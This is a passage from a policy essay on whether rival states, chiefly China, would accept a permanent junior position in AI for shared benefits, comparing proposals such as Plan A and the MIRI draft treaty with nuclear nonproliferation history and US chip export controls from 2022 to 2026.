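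Public opinion may also be easier to manage than these results imply. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked Chinese respondents about a leader who retreated in a territorial dispute. Respondents disapproved less when the leader justified the retreat in certain ways, for example by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country. This is only indirect evidence about how the Chinese public would react to an unequal treaty.

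Surveys like these show how a concession might hurt a leader at home, but a government may decide to concede anyway. Ukraine gave up its weapons after public support for keeping them had more than doubled. In India, 90 per cent of those who knew of the 1974 explosion said they were personally proud of it, but the government did not build an arsenal straight away. In China and Iran, where voters cannot remove the top leaders, the views of a few dozen officials probably matter more than those of any national sample.

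### Which findings agree

Researchers agree most that countries that feel reasonably safe seldom build the bomb, and that pressure works best on countries that depend on the one applying it. Gerzhoy's study of an alliance, Miller's statistics on sanctions, and Debs and Monteiro's histories all support the second finding, despite their different methods. This suggests that pressure is less likely to make a strong, self-reliant rival accept a junior position.

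Researchers disagree much more about status. Hymans and Mukherjee find it important in the few countries they studied closely, while the large statistical studies mostly measure other things. Almost every account covers India, but the main cause differs: the Chinese threat, Indira Gandhi's unpopularity, a leader's idea of the nation or the closing of the nuclear club. These causes could all have contributed, but we can't tell from one country which mattered most. The evidence for status is stronger for refusing treaties than for building bombs, since Brazil and Argentina refused treaties but never built bombs.

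The disagreement matters in practice because, as Sagan pointed out, protecting allies may require the United States to threaten to use nuclear weapons first, but such threats also suggest that great powers need the bomb. In 1996 he proposed giving Japan, Germany and India permanent Security Council seats on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. The seats would have compensated them for accepting a lower rank in the nonproliferation regime. India received no such offer before it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

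Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the advantages behind American nonproliferation policy are declining, so the United States will find nonproliferation deals harder to make and keep, and will have to "pay more" for them. If Mukherjee and Dehghani are right, some governments will also want recognition, and more money will not substitute for it.

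## Offers of AI benefits in return for restraint, 2022–2026

Most proposals for a similar bargain over AI come from researchers and company executives, so they do not bind any government. They concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running these models requires compute, the specialised chips and data centres that the United States and its allies largely supply.

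Dennis and Manning's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. Its advocates usually want to help poorer countries grow, help them develop their own technology, or achieve some geopolitical gain. A government seeking geopolitical gain might ask a rival to stay behind in AI in exchange for a share of the benefits.

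### Technology for a state that drops out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, works out when such an exchange would hold without an enforcer. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one collect AI discoveries, and each decides every period whether to pay for research. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI". The state that gets there first gains in every later period, and the other loses. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both.

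Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and each state is free to race.

In one of their examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. If the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three of them, the leader earns 3.15 per period and the laggard 1.35. If the leader then makes a sixth discovery and gives the laggard its fourth, each earns 0.45 more per period, and the laggard saves the 1 that research would have cost it. But the laggard will lose 4 in every period after the leader reaches transformative AI, which takes 25 periods on average.

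A laggard two discoveries behind accepts these terms, but a laggard only one behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when everyday AI is moderately valuable and a great deal depends on who wins. If everyday AI is worth less, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, but if it is worth too much, the two sides race whatever the gap.

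They also tested cash payments from the leader, which sometimes work. In other cases, the leader's advantage would keep growing until it had nothing to fear from the laggard and stopped paying. The laggard expects this, so it never agrees to stop racing. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard keeps what it has learned and could race again.

This matters for most of the later proposals, which offer income or access to AI models. Stafford and Trager mention that access without the underlying knowledge could also be offered, but they do not analyze it formally. It would probably have the same weakness as cash, since a government that has used a foreign model for ten years is no closer to building one and can lose access quickly.

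Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their main case, arguing that the superpowers shared civilian technology because several countries were close to a bomb. India fits the model quite well as a laggard too close to a bomb to give up. But the model leaves out any dislike of low rank or foreign control, so it could not explain why Mao insisted on paying for a radio station that Moscow had offered to subsidise. The model also ends when the leader wins, leaving the laggard no further moves, so any junior position the laggard has accepted by then is permanent.

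### Terms for a rival that has already lost

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a much tougher bargain in an October 2024 essay, in a passage that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in his reply, *The Hopium Wars*. A coalition of democracies would get ahead by building AI quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries, isolated and outmatched, would eventually do best to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

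Amodei thought this offer was a bit like Atoms for Peace. The resemblance is slight, because Eisenhower did not ask the Soviet Union to stop building bombs, whereas Amodei's rival would have to stop competing in AI. If that rival were China, its leaders would also be strengthening a coalition that wants to spread democracy, and they might lose power as a result. Neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy attached a condition like that to his offers.

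The essay is also unclear about how long the arrangement would last. Amodei acknowledged that the coalition's lead might be temporary, but he hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent the decades since trying to avoid a similar collapse.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar plan that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project.

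A promise of non-interference would suit Beijing better than Amodei's terms, but Aschenbrenner would have the United States make it when China could do least if the United States broke it. China would face a more severe version of the commitment problem that Stalin faced in 1946, since Stalin at least had a large army in Europe.

By January 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on denial. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that democracies should sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres. This, he says, would slow the autocracies for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He still wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, but he cannot see how democracies that halted their own work could persuade autocracies to halt too.

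The same essay gives a rival good reasons to refuse the 2024 bargain. Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He adds that the leading country may keep extending its lead, because each generation of AI can help build the next. A Chinese official who believed this would expect a junior position to be dangerous and very hard to leave.

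Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI. Such a lead, it argues, would help democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states and make safety talks with China more productive. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

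Stafford and Trager's model suggests, however, that a bigger American lead makes China readier to accept a deal but gives the United States less reason to keep one, unless the United States badly fears accidents in Chinese laboratories. Anthropic also sells frontier models and would profit from the policy it recommends, though that does not make its argument wrong.

Tegmark calls Amodei's plan a delusion. He thinks it practically guarantees that China will race too, and that someone will then build AI as capable as people before anyone knows how to control it. In his view, both countries would lose, no matter which finished first. He wants each to adopt safety standards for its own reasons, allowing AI tools that people can control and holding back the rest. Amodei also takes the risk of losing control seriously but thinks it can be managed. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that their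 real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

Tegmark's objection would be much weaker if researchers learned to control such systems, but China would still have to decide whether to accept subordinate status.

### Equal terms for the United States and China

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, assume that China would refuse. In their view, no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with far better AI would threaten its survival. They expect a superpower that fell behind to sabotage the leading project, first by spying and tampering with training, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

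China would get no payment under this arrangement. Like the United States, it would keep its own AI industry and give up only the attempt to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They suggest that the powers could later develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

China would probably resist a lasting American monopoly on advanced AI, but sabotaging AI projects may not keep the two countries level. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges in about 2010, yet Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before. Each government would also have to guess how much progress the other would tolerate.

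A joint American-Chinese laboratory would remove some of the guessing, because both countries would work on the same systems. They would have equal rank and depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a wider version, an international consortium, to the Baruch Plan and say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. Anyone proposing a joint laboratory would have to say who would be in charge, which is what Mao asked Yudin about the submarine fleet.

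The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that members ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Inspectors would have to approve runs above 10^22. The limits would bind the United States and China as much as anyone else, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead.

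An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Baruch had insisted on removing that kind of veto. The draft relies instead on permanent monitoring of chips, on each country's spies, and on a clause that lets any member attack a superintelligence project as a last resort.

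The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A state can leave the NPT more quickly and keep its nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues do not think any government is ready to sign yet.

### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which recommends a temporary slowdown that it calls Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

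*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, sets out the terms. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and find nearly all the existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that the other side can audit. Companies keep training models, but only up to a limit that rises at the same pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the most capable humans and spend about ten years making AI safe.

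Alexander writes that China might agree because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The plan extends the tie to the economy. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan therefore has the two governments confine the fastest growth to special zones that both monitor.

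Under Plan A, the leader would make the larger sacrifice, unlike in the bargains that Amodei and Aschenbrenner described. The United States would give up the kind of advantage that Anthropic wants it to lock in. Alexander thinks the United States might do this after several frightening advances convinced the government that it could not regulate its own companies while the race continued. This is possible, but an American president would have to be more afraid of AI than of China.

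The AI Futures Project intends the deal to be temporary because it expects any long agreement to break down. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a permanent pause, Plan S, would probably collapse within years or decades, and the race might then resume in worse conditions. However, in the discussion below its announcement, the group said that Plan S might be better than its own proposal.

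By about 2040, if all went well, governments would give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and the power to stop a coup, while people kept control of ordinary policy. Washington and Beijing would still be equals, but neither would make the final decision on using its own weapons, a power de Gaulle would not give even to an ally.

Critics have questioned whether the plan would keep both countries in the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal because the plan details how each side could monitor the other's chips, and destroy them if necessary, but includes no procedure for joint decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspection cannot give a government a reason to stay once technology, leaders or the balance of power have changed. He also points out that much of the monitoring equipment does not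 exist yet.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing the month Plan A appeared, reject AI arms control because they expect China to cheat. Plan A allows for some cheating. Alexander reports an estimate that China could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Stafford and Trager found that a deal can hold without any inspection of the lagging state, for instance if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful.

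These answers depend on AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips. One commenter on the announcement asked what would hold the deal together if both governments learned of a method efficient enough to run superintelligence in secret, and nobody has a good answer. But Dodge and Hochberg's objection also counts against offering China a junior position, because if China would cheat on equal terms, it would have even more reason to cheat on unequal ones.

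If the United States is the leader and China the rival, the proposals would place China as follows.

| Proposal | Rank | Control | Dependence | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | A fixed distance behind | China runs what it has but does no frontier research | On American discoveries, which China keeps | Until transformative AI, then permanent |
| Amodei (2024) | Below the democracies | The coalition | On the coalition for benefits | No end date |
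| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Below the United States | The United States and its allies | On the United States for benefits | No end date |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Equal | China, under threat of sabotage | Little | Until the powers agree on joint supervision |
| Joint laboratory | Equal | Shared | Mutual | Open to negotiation |
| Scher and colleagues | Equal | A joint council, with a veto for each | Mutual | No end date; leaving means losing chips |
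| AI Futures Project | Equal | Each regulates its own companies and audits the other's | Mutual, for new chips | A decade or two |

### Everyone else

Most of the proposals that treat China as an equal give other countries a lower status. Tegmark expects the United States and China to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into accepting their safety standards. Hendrycks and colleagues propose milder terms. Their nonproliferation rules target terrorists and rogue states, and other countries could still buy chips under licence.

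The MIRI draft is much stricter. A run on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would pass the lower training threshold in about a week at full speed. A French company planning such a run would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one. France could suggest changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore them, and could amend the treaty without French consent. Members would deny France AI chips if it stayed out, and might attack its data centres if they believed it was building superintelligence.

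India might accept the training limits, which are the same for everyone, but would surely object to a council on which China had a veto and India did not. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members and expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit them. They also hope to attract other states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Under Plan A, other countries would become what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. He considers this generous because he thinks no other country can do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo's group seems to think some of them matter more. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the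 chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so both could ask for more than observer status.

Other countries could also try to build frontier models themselves. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", which include European countries, pool their computing power and invite leading researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. By the paper's estimate, the bridge powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years but would need to invest much more to keep up after that.

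## How states have responded to second-tier access to AI, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the United States has used export rules to decide which countries can buy the best AI chips, most of which American companies design. Other governments' responses are the closest thing to a direct test of whether states will accept a junior position in AI. But Washington never offered any of them the kind of permanent settlement researchers have proposed. Its rules and licences often changed within months, so a government could accept or refuse them without committing itself for long.

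### The chip controls of October 2022

The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* quotes a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to "maintain as large a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips.

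On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories making the more advanced chips would face a "presumption of denial". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the restrictions on the grounds that China used this technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

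Like the McMahon Act of 1946, the controls withheld a technology and offered nothing in return, so China had no bargain to refuse. It still objected, and not only to the lost trade. On 13 September, after the plans leaked, the foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing its technological edge. Asia News Network's *US' planned curbs on chip exports seen as tech hegemony* (2022) includes the complaint that the United States hoped to keep China and other developing countries "forever on the lower end of the industrial chain". The complaint exaggerated American policy towards developing countries, but Sullivan's speech three days later made it look fairly accurate about China.

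### Three tiers

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the chip limits to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Nearly every other country, including India, Israel and Yemen, got a quota.

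*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the basic quota for each middle-tier country at 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. A government could double its quota by bringing its policies on export controls and technology security into line with American ones. A company that passed a security review and cut its supply ties with China could eventually have about 320,000. Because the quota measured computing power, it allowed far fewer of the newer chips. 50,000 H100s were equivalent to only about 13,000 of the GB300 chips that Nvidia was about to introduce. According to CSIS, the stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

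A middle-tier country would therefore have held a lower rank, depended on American supply and let Washington influence what it bought from China, without knowing how long the arrangement would last.

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier of the US rule on AI chip exports. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

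Poland's reaction is the most revealing because it objected to its status even though the quota barely constrained it at first. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said the country was using less than 10 per cent of its limit, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish institute PISM, also called the short-term consequences minor. Yet Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) quotes President Andrzej Duda complaining that Poland was in "the second basket", and the founder of a Polish AI company saying that this might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. The headline of Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) noted that Mongolia and Nigeria were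 in the same group.

The Poles had practical worries too. Days earlier a minister had told parliament that Poland would lead Europe in building AI factories. Standerski said that companies and public bodies could not plan several years ahead when a new American administration might change the tiers. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist in Warsaw, took the rule to mean that middle-tier countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence. Still, Poland had not come near the limit, and the anger was out of proportion to it. Dependence alone can't explain the anger, because Poland buys American fighter jets and hosts American troops without complaining of a demotion. Much of the resentment seems to have come from ranking below France and Germany, as West Germans had once resented ranking below France and Britain.

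The second tier offended Poland, but the United Arab Emirates could be fairly pleased with it. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, so a quota was an improvement for them.

Nvidia and the American chip industry's trade association also objected to the rule, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*. Exporters had 120 days to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

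Foreign resentment had therefore become an official reason for dropping the policy, though probably not the main one. The new administration wanted to sell more American technology, and Trump was in Riyadh promoting those sales on the day of the announcement. CSIS had called it naive to presume that rich, ambitious countries would accept "permanent subordination", and thought some might build a modest AI industry of their own or turn to open models, which anyone can download and run. The quotas never took effect, so CSIS's view was never tested.

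### China and the "fourth best" chip

The chip controls had still let China buy one fairly good American chip, the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to fall just under the limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the decision on television on 15 July. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* quotes him as saying that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but that "the fourth one down, we want to keep China using it". He said America would stay one step ahead of what China could make for itself, and aimed to sell enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

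Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that three agencies pushed companies harder to switch to Chinese chips. The internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the H20 until it had finished a security review. The state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

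In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 though not Nvidia's newest chip. Formal approval followed early in 2026. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) calls the result an unusual stand-off, in which the United States was willing to sell and China would not let its companies buy. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

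China loosened its limits slightly that summer. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, although the United States would have let each buy up to 100,000. They could keep the rest in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border, but Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

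About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nearly all of them must have arrived in less than four months, so someone was presumably betting that Beijing would approve the imports.

The Chinese government decided to go without the chips, but Chinese companies wanted them and paid much of the cost of that decision. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Some buyers brought in small numbers through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

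### Why China limited the chips

Lutnick's insult probably affected the timing more than the policy. Chinese officials had been steering companies away from the H20 since 2024. If wounded pride had been the main cause, China should have been more willing to accept the H200, a much better chip, yet it kept almost all of them out. Pride aside, the remark gave Beijing a reason to buy less, because a member of Trump's cabinet had said publicly that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on it.

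One security fear was that the chips might contain a hidden way to track them or switch them off. Members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks in exported chips, and on 31 July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain itself. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. The fear may have been sincere, but it can't have been overwhelming, because China later let some of its most important AI companies train models on H200s. The other fear, that Washington would cut off supplies, was reasonable, since Washington had blocked H20 exports and then allowed them again within three months.

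Industrial policy best explains the details. Beijing wanted companies to use the H200 for training new models, which Chinese chips do less well, and Chinese processors for running finished ones. If companies could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have lost the customers they need to improve. Analysts quoted by Feng describe the limited purchases as a way to ease a temporary shortage while Chinese firms catch up. China set ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, before the controls, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that American restrictions only strengthened an existing drive for self-sufficiency.

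Bargaining may also have played a part. During trade talks in 2025, China reportedly asked the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that Huawei needs for its own AI chips. The request suggests China cared more about making chips than about buying finished ones, much as Mao had wanted Soviet help with building submarines but not a joint fleet. Beijing could use the stock in Hong Kong in later talks by admitting it quickly in return for a concession, but there is no public evidence that it has offered to.

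China seems to treat American chips as a temporary supplement and to refuse to build its industry on them, as a government that expects to catch up would. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. American and Chinese restrictions on chips may still have slowed Chinese companies. The United States never offered China a lower position with a secure supply of chips, so we can't tell whether China would have refused that too.

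### What China says about unequal agreements

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist in May 2026 that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which foreign powers forced China to open its ports and give up territory. According to the article, this history has made officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or "lock them into a second-tier status".

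Zhao was summarising what strategists think, and no Chinese leader has rejected a specific AI bargain on these grounds. But China's diplomacy is consistent with his summary. When American officials and technical experts came to Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI safety, China sent political officials who refused to discuss it until the United States lifted its chip controls. That November, Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. India had behaved similarly in the 1960s, when it signed a test ban that applied equally to everyone and refused the unequal NPT. The agreement with Biden was not binding, however, and probably required neither government to change its plans, so Xi gave up very little by accepting it.

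China's official proposals emphasise equality. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has also called on the West to share AI equipment with poor countries, and its diplomats have suggested pausing AI development.

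Some Americans doubt that China means this. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concerns about safety were meant "to make the Americans look bad". A country that is behind also has an interest in equal rules, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, and China might like them less if it took the lead. China also wants to host the new organisation in Shanghai, which would raise its standing.

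Chinese officials would have to explain any junior position to an audience that has heard for years that the United States wants to hold China down, whether or not they believe it themselves. The introduction to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with a Fudan University scholar, describes a single campaign that began when the first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei and has only intensified since.

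### The Gulf states and Britain

The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions that China would have strongly objected to. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and American companies would help run. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies.

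The Commerce Department did not approve sales of advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain until November 2025. Each could buy up to 35,000, subject to security and reporting requirements. Neither government quarrelled publicly over the delay. Both rely on the United States for military protection and neither could soon have made such chips itself, so they gave up little actual independence. They also gained standing, since the campus would make Abu Dhabi one of the world's main AI centres. The Emirates has kept some independence by developing its own open models.

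Britain was in the top tier of the diffusion rule and had less to object to. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a technology agreement covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, and American companies promised to spend billions of pounds on British data centres. In December the United States suspended work on the agreement because of unrelated trade disputes, including one over food standards. Britain kept negotiating, as it had after the cancellation of Skybolt. It has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies, a small sum compared with what the leading American companies spend on data centres.

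### India and Europe

India has relied on foreign AI technology while developing some of its own. In March 2024 its government approved an AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, mainly to give Indian researchers and companies cheap access to chips, most of them American. It later chose an Indian start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model. The diffusion rule put India in the middle tier, below Japan and Australia, its partners in a security group with the United States. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group on AI supply chains, without India, which critics in Delhi took as a snub. India joined two months later.

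India has responded to second-tier access to AI much more mildly than it responded to the NPT. It had no need to refuse, because accepting American chips did not oblige it to give up any AI work, and Pax Silica admitted it almost at once. If the diffusion rule had stayed in force, it would have been a harder test of whether India would accept second-tier status.

European leaders talk most about technological sovereignty, which usually means being able to run essential services without another state's permission. In 2023 the EU adopted a law to expand its chip industry, and in February 2025 it announced that it would raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres. That same month, French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment. He has also promoted the French company Mistral as an alternative to American AI developers.

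This independence is limited because they still buy American chips. Mistral planned to start its own data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips. In a trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Seven months earlier, it had protested against restrictions imposed on similar grounds. The later terms were easier to accept because they applied to the whole EU and were negotiated, though the EU was also under pressure from American tariffs. De Gaulle's France built its own enrichment plant when the United States would not supply uranium, but no European company can yet make a substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

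### When the best model is not for sale

Until 2026, a country that could not build a frontier model could usually pay to use one, unless it was missing from an American company's list of supported countries. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in computer security that the company would not release it to the public. According to The Economist, Chinese state media were sceptical at first but then acknowledged that no earlier model had been as good at cyber-attacks. A Russian broadcaster thought it more dangerous than a nuclear bomb.

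Both were reacting more to what the model could do than to their exclusion from it. But The Economist also found suspicion in Chinese discussion of Mythos that American laboratories use safety as an excuse to control how the technology develops. The nuclear powers met similar suspicion when they argued that other countries could not safely have bombs. Anthropic had a good reason for limiting access, since a criminal with Mythos could do a great deal of damage, but the decision would look the same to an outsider if the company were only protecting an American lead.

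For countries other than China and the United States, the consequences depend on how long such a gap lasts. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that these countries can choose only between forms of "managed dependency". They can tolerate this for now because open models have repeatedly come close to the best closed ones within months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a government that wants to rely less on the United States may end up relying on China. It can keep running a model it has already downloaded whatever either country decides, but it will need someone else to supply newer ones.

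## Why junior status in AI may cost more than forgoing nuclear weapons

A rival that agreed to stay behind in AI permanently would probably give up more than West Germany or Japan did when they promised not to build nuclear weapons. It also could not change course in a few years, as a government that buys American chips or downloads Chinese models today can.

### A condition for accepting

A state that judged an offer only by its likely results would accept a junior position if:

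> (benefits × chance they continue) + (guarantee × chance the guarantor keeps it) ≥ value of its own programme − cost of the programme − expected punishment

The left side is the offer, and the right side is what the state expects if it refuses. The value of its own programme includes security and standing as well as money, and allows for the chance that the programme fails. Expected punishment is the harm that sanctions or an attack would do, multiplied by their likelihood.

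This condition is crude because it sets the value of a broken promise at zero, although a state that has dismantled its own programme may end up worse off than if it had never signed. It also assumes that pride and money can be measured on the same scale. Still, it shows where an ally in 1970 and an AI rival differ.

| Term | Non-nuclear ally, 1970 | AI rival |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Reactors, fuel and trade | AI models, computing power or income |
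| Chance they continue | Fairly high, since the supplier wanted a strong ally | Lower, since the supplier may prefer a weak rival |
| Guarantee | American troops and nuclear weapons | A promise not to attack or interfere |
| Chance the guarantor keeps it | Uncertain, but helped by troops on the spot | Falls if the gap in power widens |
| Value of own programme | A small arsenal | Economic growth, science, intelligence and weapons |
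| Cost | High, with little commercial return | Very high, but sales repay some of it |
| Expected punishment | Loss of protection and trade | Chip controls, many of them already in force |

West Germany probably would have lost more than it gained by building nuclear weapons. A small arsenal would have added little to the American protection it already had, and it might have lost that protection by building one. China has its own nuclear weapons and no American protection to lose. The United States already restricts China's chip supply, so refusing an AI deal would bring less new punishment.

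Suppose a rival values its own AI programme at 100, expects to spend 20 on it and expects to lose another 10 through punishment. Refusing is then worth 70. If the leader offers benefits worth 90 but no guarantee, the rival should accept only if it thinks the benefits are at least 78 per cent likely to continue. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even a very generous offer requires a lot of trust.

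### More than a weapon

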